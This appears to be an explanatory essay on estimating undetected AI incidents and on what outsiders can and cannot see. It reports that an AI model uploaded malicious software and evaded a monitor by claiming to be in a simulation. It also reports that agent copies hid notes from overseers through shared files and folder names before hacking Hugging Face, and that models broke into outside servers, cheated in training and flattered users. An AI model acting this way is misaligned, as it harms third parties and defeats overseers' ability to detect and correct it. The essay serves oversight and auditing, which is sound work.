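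The wide search may have missed things too. Anthropic tested a Claude-based monitor on the transcript of the worst incident, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The reviewers in the wide search evidently did better, since they found this incident again, but Anthropic already knew about it and what such a case looked like.

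The earlier searches and the wide one found the same four incidents, so the capture-recapture formula would give an estimated total of four, with none undetected. But the same company ran all of these searches and looked for similar signs, so they could all have missed a type of break-in that leaves different signs.

The total also depends on what counts as an incident. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, including Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved American government agencies' websites. Counting these would raise the total even though Claude's behaviour had not changed. Similarly, the fraud estimates range from 0.29 to 0.52 depending on the kind of misconduct.

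### What a better test would look like

Trouble with Irregular's tests led Anthropic to re-examine old records, but Irregular's role differs from Arthur Andersen's. Andersen's clients seem to have been ordinary companies that happened to share an auditor, whereas Anthropic found the break-ins in Irregular's tests because those tests had a particular fault. Comparing Irregular's tests with others would therefore show mainly that the fault existed.

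A company could avoid this problem by choosing at random what to examine closely. Suppose it has 1,000 batches of tests and searches 100 of them thoroughly. The thorough search finds serious faults in 4 of the 100 (4%), while ordinary checks find them in 9 of the other 900 (1%). Because random choice makes the two groups alike on average, the company can estimate that ordinary checks catch about a quarter of what a thorough search would find. As with Andersen's clients, a quarter would be an upper limit on the share of all serious faults caught, because the thorough search would miss some too. For very rare incidents, the company would need many more batches.

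Companies can run such tests on themselves, but a sceptic would want an outsider to choose the sample. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic had already given METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate the four break-ins.

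Giving an evaluator access doesn't always let the public check the results. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a reasonable motive. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, though METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed something.

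Other organisations that run such tests can search their own records. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of AI agents hacking anyone. It is less clear whether other AI companies will look as hard. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report incidents begin only once a company knows about them. A company can therefore avoid the expense of a search, and the embarrassment of reporting what it might find, by not searching, unless the law also requires it to search.

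### What outsiders are least likely to see

Outsiders are unlikely to see what a model does while only its developer is using it, unless it damages something of theirs. OpenAI's escaped models are an example. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports that the trouble began on 7 May 2026, when OpenAI gave an unreleased model tasks that should have been impossible. Copies of the model used shared files to leave one another notes about weaknesses they had found. OpenAI discovered the notes and stopped the agents from posting them in early July, but the agents began using folder names as messages instead. On 9 July they got into Hugging Face's servers.

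OpenAI apparently didn't know that its agents had hacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face announced the breach a week later. Hugging Face had noticed the breach, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its own incidents had not noticed anything. They might never have found out if Anthropic hadn't gone looking.

Faults in training are also hard to detect, because users see only the finished model. Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, tended to get high scores by cheating. In April 2026 the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to check them, and flagged more than 10% for problems ranging from broken instructions to rewards for cheating. Its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms.

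Even the company that trained a model has difficulty tracing its behaviour back to such faults. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, behaving worse than the company's ordinary models. This makes it plausible that flawed training contributed to the four break-ins, which Anthropic had first described as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, but it could not find a single cause in their training. An outsider with only the victims' server logs could not have traced the behaviour to training at all.

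A safety procedure that nobody carries out leaves even less evidence, because the product can look the same without it. In two such cases, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without clearance, and the biology filter did not run on contractors' conversations with Claude. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to Claude without the filter, and that the outside vendors who vetted them did not adequately screen many of them. The contractors could hardly report the failure, because they couldn't tell whether the filter was off or had found nothing wrong.

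Slow harms are hard to detect for a different reason, because each conversation may contain nothing wrong. To find out whether years of help from a chatbot make people worse at writing or less inclined to see their friends, a researcher would have to follow many people for a long time and compare them with people who used it less. OpenAI's 2025 experiment on loneliness lasted 28 days. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data on how people use AI. Other researchers can use the companies' published analyses, which often address questions the companies chose, or public collections of conversations, which overrepresent casual use. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its data, though it collected the data for them.

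In 2025 families could read the messages of relatives who had died, which were often explicit. But some people harmed by a chatbot never connect the harm to it. Someone who leaves a good job because ChatGPT praised a weak business plan will probably blame the market or bad luck when the business fails. They have no reason to complain to OpenAI, and a researcher who found the conversation would see only a satisfied user.
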